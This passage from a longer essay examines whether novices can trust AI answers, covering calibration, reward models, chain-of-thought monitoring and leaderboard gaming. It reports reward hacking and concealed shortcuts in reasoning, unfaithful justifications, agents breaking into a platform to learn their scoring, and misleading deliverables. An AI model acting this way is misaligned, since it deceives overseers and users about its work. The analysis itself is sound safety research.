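An adviser is *calibrated* if its answers are right as often as its stated confidence implies. Suppose the 60 per cent model from the worked example answers 100 questions. It gives 90 per cent confidence on 50 of them and gets 45 right, and it gives 30 per cent confidence on the other 50 and gets 15 right. The model is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence is a good cue to whether an answer is right. It gives 90 per cent confidence on 45 of its 60 right answers but only 5 of its 40 wrong ones, which is a likelihood ratio of 6.

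If training leads the model to attach 90 per cent confidence to every answer, the ratio falls to 1, and a novice who believes the number will overestimate the model's accuracy by 30 percentage points. Attaching 60 per cent to every answer would restore calibration, but the confidence still wouldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. A novice needs confidence that is calibrated and varies with the quality of the answer.

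OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence that training can damage calibration. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions before and after post-training, using the probability it assigned to each option as its confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. Post-training included steps other than RLHF, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the damage came from training on human approval.

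These probabilities are also internal to the model, and users normally see only its words. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model that is internally 70 per cent confident in each of its answers to 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but it phrases every answer as "The answer is X", so users get no warning about the 15 mistakes. DeVilling argues that RLHF produces indifference to truth in Frankfurt's sense, which requires no intention to deceive, because the reward depends on the impression an answer makes. This argument goes too far if it means that truth has no effect on the reward, since raters who can check an answer will mark down a false one. The trivia example holds either way, because a model can have good information about its own reliability and leave it out of its answers.

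### Longer explanations make people more confident

Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information reaches users. People read a model's answers with its explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. With the model's ordinary explanations, they overestimated its accuracy. Their estimates also distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's internal probabilities did.

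Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Length, like density of facts, is a better sign of knowledge in a person than in a language model, which can write three paragraphs in support of any answer. The experiment suggests that raters who can't check an answer would reward length. It doesn't show that training on approval made explanations longer, because the researchers chose the lengths themselves.

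Steyvers and colleagues also adjusted the explanations so that the certainty of their wording matched the model's internal confidence. People then estimated more accurately how likely the answers were to be right, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model already had this information, and novices could use it once it appeared in the text. These results don't show whether raters would give such hedged answers good marks.

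### Do tests and raters reward confident guesses?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students who guess on a hard exam because a blank earns nothing. They argue that some false statements are statistically inevitable when a model learns to predict text, because it can't always distinguish facts from plausible errors. They think the errors persist because most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and SWE-bench.

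Under such marking, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues want to change the marking of existing tests instead of adding new ones for hallucination. They suggest announcing a threshold *t*, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

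which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 75 per cent, a mistake costs 3 points, and a model that is 50 per cent sure would lose a point on average by answering.

This explains why models guess more fully than it explains their confident tone, because a test that marks only the final answer gives "probably Paris" and "certainly Paris" the same point. The tone seems more likely to come from raters. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* cites research in which annotators often preferred confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, a preference that reward models then learn. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng and colleagues (2024) tested reward models and found that they gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, whatever their quality.

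Current models differ greatly in how often they guess. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis introduced its hallucination rate in 2025, it defined the rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. Most of the other questions in that group were abstentions. In October 2026, Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reported the firm's rates as 15 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest among leading models, and 54 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, although the two had the same score on the firm's general index of ability.

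If that definition still applies, the difference matters a lot to a novice. Suppose two models can each answer 60 questions out of 100 correctly. On the other 40, the first gives a wrong answer 15 per cent of the time and the second 54 per cent, and otherwise they say "I don't know". The first model's answers are then right about 91 per cent of the time, and the second's about 74 per cent. "I don't know" is a crude statement of confidence, but a model that says it readily makes its other answers more credible. These rates don't measure calibration, though, because they don't record how sure a model claimed to be of the answers it gave.

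### Training on scored confidence

Developers can also reward calibration directly. If a model states a confidence *q* and its answer has probability *p* of being right, they can subtract a penalty equal to the square of the difference between *q* and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. This is the Brier score, which forecasting contests also use. The average penalty is

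*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

and it is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Exaggerating confidence costs as much as understating it by the same amount. Under a reward model that prefers confident answers, by contrast, raising *q* always pays.

With the penalty alone, a model could give an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence and lose nothing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) fixes this by adding a point for a right answer. If the model states its true chance of being right, *p*, its average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

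In their experiments, this reward greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy, even on kinds of questions the models had not been trained on. Training on correctness alone made calibration worse, much as it made solutions harder to read in Kirchner's experiment.

Turtel and colleagues (2025) had similar success with real events in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They trained a fairly small model on prediction-market questions and rewarded it according to how the events turned out. The model became about as accurate as OpenAI's much larger o1 and considerably better calibrated.

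Scoring a model's stated confidence can therefore restore it as a cue, at least where developers eventually learn the right answer. But both studies trained models to state a number, and most users read prose. A developer who scored the numbers but let raters judge the prose could end up with the model DeVilling describes, which is calibrated internally but sounds certain to users.

### How candid is a model's reasoning?

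Many current models write a step-by-step text, called a *chain of thought*, before the final answer. Users often see only a summary, but developers can read the whole text, and they use it to look for misbehaviour that the answer doesn't reveal. The chain of thought may resemble the explanation in the answer, but raters judge that explanation, whereas developers can leave the chain of thought out of the reward.

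Even so, the text isn't a complete record of what influenced the answer. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, describes an April 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. When the researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hint.

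Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava objected in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. That is a good reason not to read the 25 per cent as the share of honest reasoning. But the text still leaves out the hint, which is a problem for a reader who needs to know about it.

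Reading more of the reasoning can even make a checker miss more violations. Exame reports a simulation by AISI in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by the earlier GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19 per cent of them when it had a log of the earlier model's actions, and 51 per cent when it also had the full chain of thought. OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of cases or explain why it missed more with the reasoning, and in other experiments a monitor caught more problems when it could read the reasoning. AISI points to the risk that models from one family share blind spots. The reasoning may also have contained a plausible excuse that swayed the checker much as a good argument sways a novice.

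### Google's accidental penalty

These experiments show that reasoning can be incomplete, but not what happens when the reasoning itself affects the reward. Google had evidence on this because of a mistake. Developers often penalise a model for taking shortcuts, such as passing a test without solving the problem it was meant to check. In one small training run, which was not part of any production model, such a penalty accidentally acted on the model's written reasoning. Google analysed the run in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

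- Terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that go with shortcuts became 26 per cent more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Google also looked at a comparable run with the reasoning hidden. Mentions of shortcuts in that run stayed roughly constant throughout training, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

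The 61 per cent figure is for words, not shortcuts. If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the model mentioned only about 10 per cent fewer of them, and took roughly four times as many without mentioning them. Anyone tracking only the vocabulary of the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working well.

Someone reading the reasoning can take it as a sign of honesty when no shortcut is mentioned. If honest solutions never mention one, then before training such reasoning was about 8.9 times as likely with an honest solution as with a shortcut, because only 11.2 per cent of shortcuts went unmentioned. By the end of training, it was only 2.7 times as likely. If a fifth of all solutions had been shortcuts at the start and the number then rose by 26 per cent, the chance that a solution was really a shortcut when its reasoning mentioned none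 would have risen from about 3 to 11 per cent.

Few examples of training damaging a cue are this clear. The reward acted on the cue itself, the solutions gave separate evidence of what the model had done, and a run without the pressure provided a comparison. By contrast, the GPT-4o update changed several things at once, and in most of the persuasion experiments the researchers couldn't tell which features the reward had acted on. But this was one small run that Google analysed afterwards, not a planned experiment, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models.

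A model could produce these figures without deciding to hide anything. The penalty made the model less likely to mention shortcuts in its reasoning. It could avoid the penalty by solving the problem properly or by taking the shortcut without mentioning it, and the second was presumably often easier.

### Why candour is harder to reward than calibration

Google avoids training against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning. *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the safety report, quotes the company's explanation that it considers chain-of-thought monitoring one of its most effective techniques and wants to preserve it. When a monitor finds a shortcut, Google repairs the training task that allowed it. This removes the reward for the shortcut without making the reasoning part of the reward.

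This is nearly the opposite of the remedy for overconfidence, where developers made stated confidence more reliable by including it in the reward. They could do so because they could compare stated confidence with the result. To score candour in the same way, they would have to compare the written reasoning with whatever actually produced the answer, and they usually have no independent record of that.

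Developers could reward a model for admitting shortcuts that they can detect without reading its reasoning. But they hardly need those admissions, and when they can't detect a shortcut, they don't know whether to reward or punish the model's silence. The method would help only if a habit of admitting detectable shortcuts carried over to undetectable ones. It might, but the model could also learn to admit only the kinds that developers catch.

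Keeping the reasoning out of the reward has a drawback too, because developers who notice bad reasoning have to find another way to correct it. They also have to keep the reasoning from affecting the reward indirectly. For example, if users can read the reasoning before they rate an answer, a reward based on their ratings will partly depend on how the reasoning looks. Mowshowitz thinks that developers have not yet trained on reasoning hard enough to meaningfully damage monitoring, but that monitoring is becoming harder for other reasons, possibly including indirect pressure of this general kind.

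### Will the reasoning stay informative?

According to TNW (2026), around forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere said in July 2025 that the chance to monitor models' reasoning was new and fragile. They asked developers to measure how well monitoring works, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

One such measure is *controllability*, how well a model can follow instructions about the form of its own reasoning. A model that can't keep a word out of its chain of thought would probably struggle to keep a plan out of it. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study from March 2026 that gave more than 13 models instructions such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". The models followed these instructions in 0.1 to 36.1 per cent of cases, and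 most models did so in fewer than 10 per cent. GPT-5.2 flagged that it had used a forbidden word and then used it four more times. When the instructions applied to the final answer, the models followed them in 38 to 69 per cent of cases.

In that study, reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards cut controllability to less than a tenth of its earlier level. Later evidence is less encouraging. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro could control its reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't exist yet. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning can also increase controllability, as can training on text written by other models. The effect may therefore depend on the kind of reinforcement learning.

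Pachocki and colleagues also measured how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text did better at this, as did models with certain design changes. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect more capable models to become harder to monitor. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward can't prevent this part of the problem, because a model that needs fewer written steps gives readers less to check, even if those steps are candid.

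## Track records, leaderboards and results anyone can check

A novice who can't assess an answer may still be able to find out how often its source has been right before. Goldman thinks this may be a novice's best evidence, although at first it seems impossible to use. To score an expert's past answers, someone has to know which were right, and a novice has no usable opinions about the field.

Goldman's solution is that a claim only experts can judge now, such as the prediction of an eclipse, can become one that anyone can check later. If an astronomer's eclipse predictions keep coming true, a novice can infer that the astronomer has some special way of knowing, without learning what it is. Likewise, someone who has no idea what is wrong with an air conditioner can see that it runs again after a repair.

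A correct answer is unlikely to be luck when there are many possible answers. A doctor chooses among tens of thousands of medicines, so a cure is seldom a lucky guess. Correct answers to yes-or-no questions are weaker evidence. If 1,024 people answer ten of them by tossing a coin, on average one will get all ten right, and a novice who hears only about that person will see a perfect record. So it matters how many candidates there were and who chose which results to publish.

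### When everyone follows the best record

Levy objected that laypeople can't read most track records. Huang argues in *Track Records* that records can mislead even when they are complete, accurate and public. In Huang's computer simulation, scientists estimate how often a coin lands heads. In each round, every scientist tosses the coin once and revises their estimate, with some random error. They also move their estimates towards the average estimate of the colleagues who have best predicted the tosses so far.

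Listening to the best predictors made the group less accurate than a group whose members relied only on their own tosses, and it made a scientist's reputation a much poorer guide to accuracy. Good records in the early rounds are mostly luck. The lucky scientists attract followers, and opinions converge before records become a useful guide to accuracy. After that, opinions are too similar for records to show whose is better. If the coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time and two scientists put the figure at 70 and 72 per cent, it would take about 8,400 tosses under Huang's scoring rule for the better estimate's lead to reach twice its standard error.

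The best remedy was for the scientists to ignore each other for the first 50 tosses. Listening after that made them much more accurate. Having half of them choose their sources at random helped less. Unlike pure novices, these scientists have evidence of their own. Huang notes that a similar model by Bruner and Holman gave more optimistic results, partly because its scientists learned slowly whom to trust. The danger seems to come from many people acting on a short track record.

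People can judge a human expert on predictions from ten years ago, but an AI model has usually been replaced before its long-range predictions come due. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 entered one public ranking on 10 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 2 September, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, and Fable 5.2 was out by November. A model's record may not carry over to its successor. The two versions of GPT-4o in the persuasion study had the same name, but the newer one's claims were accurate less often.

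### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into a rating

The best-known public record for chatbots, Chatbot Arena, consists largely of novices' votes. The website began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, was later renamed LMArena, and is now called Arena. Its data trained one of Wen's reward models. A user types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one or declares a tie. In 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

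The site chooses the model ratings that make the actual votes most probable, because a share of wins would penalise models that had faced strong opponents.

The ratings use the same scale that Khan and colleagues used for debaters. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 per cent of votes, and a lead of 10 points about 51 per cent. The method is otherwise the same as for training a reward model, except that it gives one number to each model instead of each answer. The rating measures approval, and with millions of votes it can be very precise.

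Some voters know the subject, and many can test the answer, for example by running code. But when the person who asked can't judge the answer, their vote records a novice's impression. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical queries. That seems too broad for answers that users can test, but about right for the rest.

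*Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that evaluators preferred answers with factual errors to answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities made language-model judges better at assessing it, but did not significantly improve crowd workers' assessments, as one would expect if the workers couldn't recognise the errors.

LMArena says its users' preferences have already changed how developers train models and which ones they release. Developers also pay the site for evaluations, according to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*.

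### Private tests and the best of 27 versions

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 2 million contests between models on the site. Several of them work for Cohere, whose own models compete there. They found that some developers tested many versions of a model under anonymous names and published a score only for the version they chose. They counted 10 such versions tested by Google between January and March 2025, and 27 by Meta, which was about to release Llama 4. They found none from academic laboratories.

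This is best-of-N applied to whole models. The highest of several ratings is, on average, higher than a single rating. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of a small model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Each rating was uncertain by roughly 20 points or more in either direction, so the gap between the identical copies was well within chance, but a company that can keep the higher score still benefits from it.

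The size of the advantage is in dispute. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one part of their paper, and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the simulation assumed an arbitrary spread between versions. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in. Arena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer.

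Fresh votes remove the part of the winning version's lead that came from luck in who happened to vote. They will confirm the rest, which is a real difference in how much users like the version. Arena regards this as a benefit because it helps developers find their best models. That is true if users like the version for its better answers, but more votes will also keep a version at the top if users like it because it flatters them. Willison thought the operators had missed the main point, which is that hiding the other scores encourages developers to game the site.

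Singh and colleagues also tested what a developer gains by training on the site's data. They trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of examples that came from the site. GPT-4o judged each copy's answers against those of a version of Llama on 500 prompts from site users. The researchers also scored each copy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Share of training examples from the site | Wins against Llama on site prompts | Correct answers on MMLU |
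|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The copies became much better at winning without becoming more knowledgeable. Arena reasonably objects that a language model judged this test, so the result doesn't show how many human votes the training would win. But the site's prompts seem easy to practise for. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3 per cent of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word the following month. They also estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data.

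### Llama 4

In April 2025 an "experimental" version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the LMArena leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many users assumed Meta had released this model. When they tried the public version, it didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had favored.

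In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised "to optimize for human preference". They released more than 2,000 of the entry's contests for inspection and added the public version of the model to the site. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said in an interview quoted by Willison that the public version had no such tuning and therefore ranked lower.

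This is a rare comparison between two versions of one model, where the developer had tuned only the experimental version for voters. The tuning evidently won votes, but the experimental version may not have been wrong more often, because a model can add emojis and enthusiasm to the same facts. In that case its rank would be misleading even though its answers were no worse.

### Correcting for style

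LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, already had a partial remedy. Its *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a correction for the length of answers and for formatting such as headings, bold type and lists. The method fits an equation in which the odds of winning depend on the two models' ratings and on the differences in style between their answers, then uses it to estimate how a model would do against an answer of the same length and format. The correction changed the ranking noticeably.

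The correction can deal with cues the operators have thought of and can count. They later added emojis and positive sentiment to it, though Arena cautions that a positive tone may accompany better answers, so correcting for it could also remove real quality. Training can also favour features nobody has listed. For example, a confident false statement may have the same length, format and tone as a true one.

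### Arena's rules and methods in 2026

Arena's April 2026 rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let developers test several unreleased versions of a model and see the results privately. If a developer then releases one, its score stays "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. A developer that wants a public score before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. These rules address lucky scores and the confusion over Llama 4, but developers can still choose the version that voters like best.

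Arena cleans up its data by filtering out repeated prompts and users with anomalous voting patterns. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests between models partway through. Arena found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier replies. It now corrects for both biases.

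Since July 2026 the site has also ranked some new models by predicted approval, before people have voted on them. Arena predicts the votes with a reward model trained on millions of past votes. For models released after April 2026, the reward model's ranking had a correlation of more than 0.98 with the ranking from live votes. Arena suggests using the scores to shortlist the best candidates from a large pool. Heavy selection of this kind might weaken the correlation, because it tends to make predicted approval diverge from actual approval.

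Agent Arena, a separate ranking launched in June 2026, relies less on votes and more on signs of how a task went, such as whether users downloaded the files or asked for another attempt. In October the site added an index of unauthorised actions, false attribution and false reports that a task was complete. These measures are closer than votes to a record of results, but they are hard to design. Until September, one score counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that got everything right the first time earned no credit and one that made more mistakes had more chances to earn it.

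### Tests with fixed answers

A benchmark with an answer key avoids much of this, because a persuasive wrong answer scores no points. But the novice still has to trust whoever wrote the key. Mantell and Stewart (*The Epoch Brief*, October 2026) reported on eight benchmarks that the research group Epoch AI had examined. Epoch verified one, judged three to be flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

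Scores on a sound benchmark can still be too high for several reasons:

- **Contamination.** The test questions may have got into the training data. If a model can answer 60 per cent of questions by itself and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, it will score 68 per cent.
- **Selective reporting.** Suppose ten versions of a model are each right 60 per cent of the time. On a test of 200 questions, the luckiest of them will score about 65 per cent on average.
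- **Training towards the test.** Developers can train a model on similar questions. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching a student for the SAT, the US college admissions test. The student does learn something, but the score exaggerates how much.

Agents may also try to find out how they are scored. In August 2026, METR investigated agents that had broken into the platform Hugging Face during a test and found that they had done so apparently mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

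Even without gaming, a benchmark score can be a poor guide to other work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported on six models that attempted tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks.

A top place on the index therefore doesn't guarantee work of that standard, but this isn't evidence that anyone gamed the benchmarks. Benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to mark, unlike much real work. A single index can also hide differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put the earlier GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind in software engineering.

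Tests of real work have limits too. An October round of Epoch's test had only 11 tasks, all from one research group, and the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but found it weak at software engineering. Someone who needs legal help would learn more from a record of legal work than from an overall ranking.

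### Forecasts

A model can't have memorised the answer to a question about the future, and it can't score well by impressing the judge if the rules for settling the question are clear. Developers can even train a model on the outcomes of its forecasts, as Turtel and colleagues did, without making its record worthless, because the way to raise the score is to forecast better.

A long record is better evidence than winning one contest, because a contest with many entrants will often have a lucky winner. But the record shows only that a model can put good probabilities on questions that are settled soon enough for someone to score the forecasts. This format suits a question such as whether a bill will pass by August, but not whether the bill would do more good than harm, which may be what a voter wants to know.

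### Machine-checked proofs

A machine-checked proof states every step in a formal language, and a program verifies that each step follows. A novice can rely on the result without understanding the proof. Selecting experts for laypeople's approval can't make this cue less reliable, because a sound checker never accepts a false statement.

A machine-checked proof establishes only the exact statement that was checked. If a model proves that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size, the proof doesn't cover larger inputs or other kinds of fault. Somebody still has to judge whether the formal statement captures what the user needs, and most users lack the expertise to do so. Few medical or legal questions have a formal statement.

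### Repairs that visibly work

A successful repair shows that a particular fault is gone. Goldman adds that the novice should credit the expert only after seeing the system recover faster than untreated ones do, since many illnesses clear up without help. A repair can also succeed without having been necessary, as in Levy's example of the brake pads.

Customers also struggle to check results when the expert controls what they see. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes the Remote Labor Index, for which people grade AI agents' work on 240 real freelance projects. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of the design, but its 3D model was flawed. A client who looked only at the picture would have thought the job was successful. An evaluator had to open the model in the right software to find the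 flaws. AI judges greatly overrated GPT-5.5, giving it almost three times the score that human evaluators did.

### Does a good record carry over to other questions?

Goldman lets novices generalize quite far from a good track record. An astronomer who is right about eclipses is probably right about other things in astronomy, because she draws on the same knowledge for both. The people she trains are probably reliable too. This is reasonable for human experts, who usually learn a field as a whole.

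With language models, there is a particular reason to doubt that a good record in one area carries over to others. Developers can reward a model for being right where they have an automatic check or a later outcome, and a novice can find a good record in these same areas. Elsewhere, the reward has depended more on approval. A model may therefore have earned an excellent record in mathematics through one kind of training, while another kind shaped its advice about a marriage. Its record comes disproportionately from the areas where the training signal was closest to the truth, so it is not a random sample of its answers.

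How much this matters depends on how far good habits spread, and the evidence on that is mixed. When Damani and colleagues rewarded calibration, it also improved on kinds of questions they hadn't trained on. But Anthropic, using a classifier, found sycophancy about four times as often in conversations about spirituality as in personal guidance generally, and a model's advice about spirituality seldom has a result that anyone can check.

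A novice can sometimes build a small track record closer to their own question. Someone with a legal dispute could give a model the facts of several similar cases that have ended, leave out the outcomes, and count how often it predicts them. Obscure cases are better for this, because the model may have read about famous ones. But deciding which cases are similar takes some of the expertise the novice lacks. If nobody can ever settle a question, such as whether a different treatment would have saved a particular patient, the nearest checkable questions may not be very similar to it.
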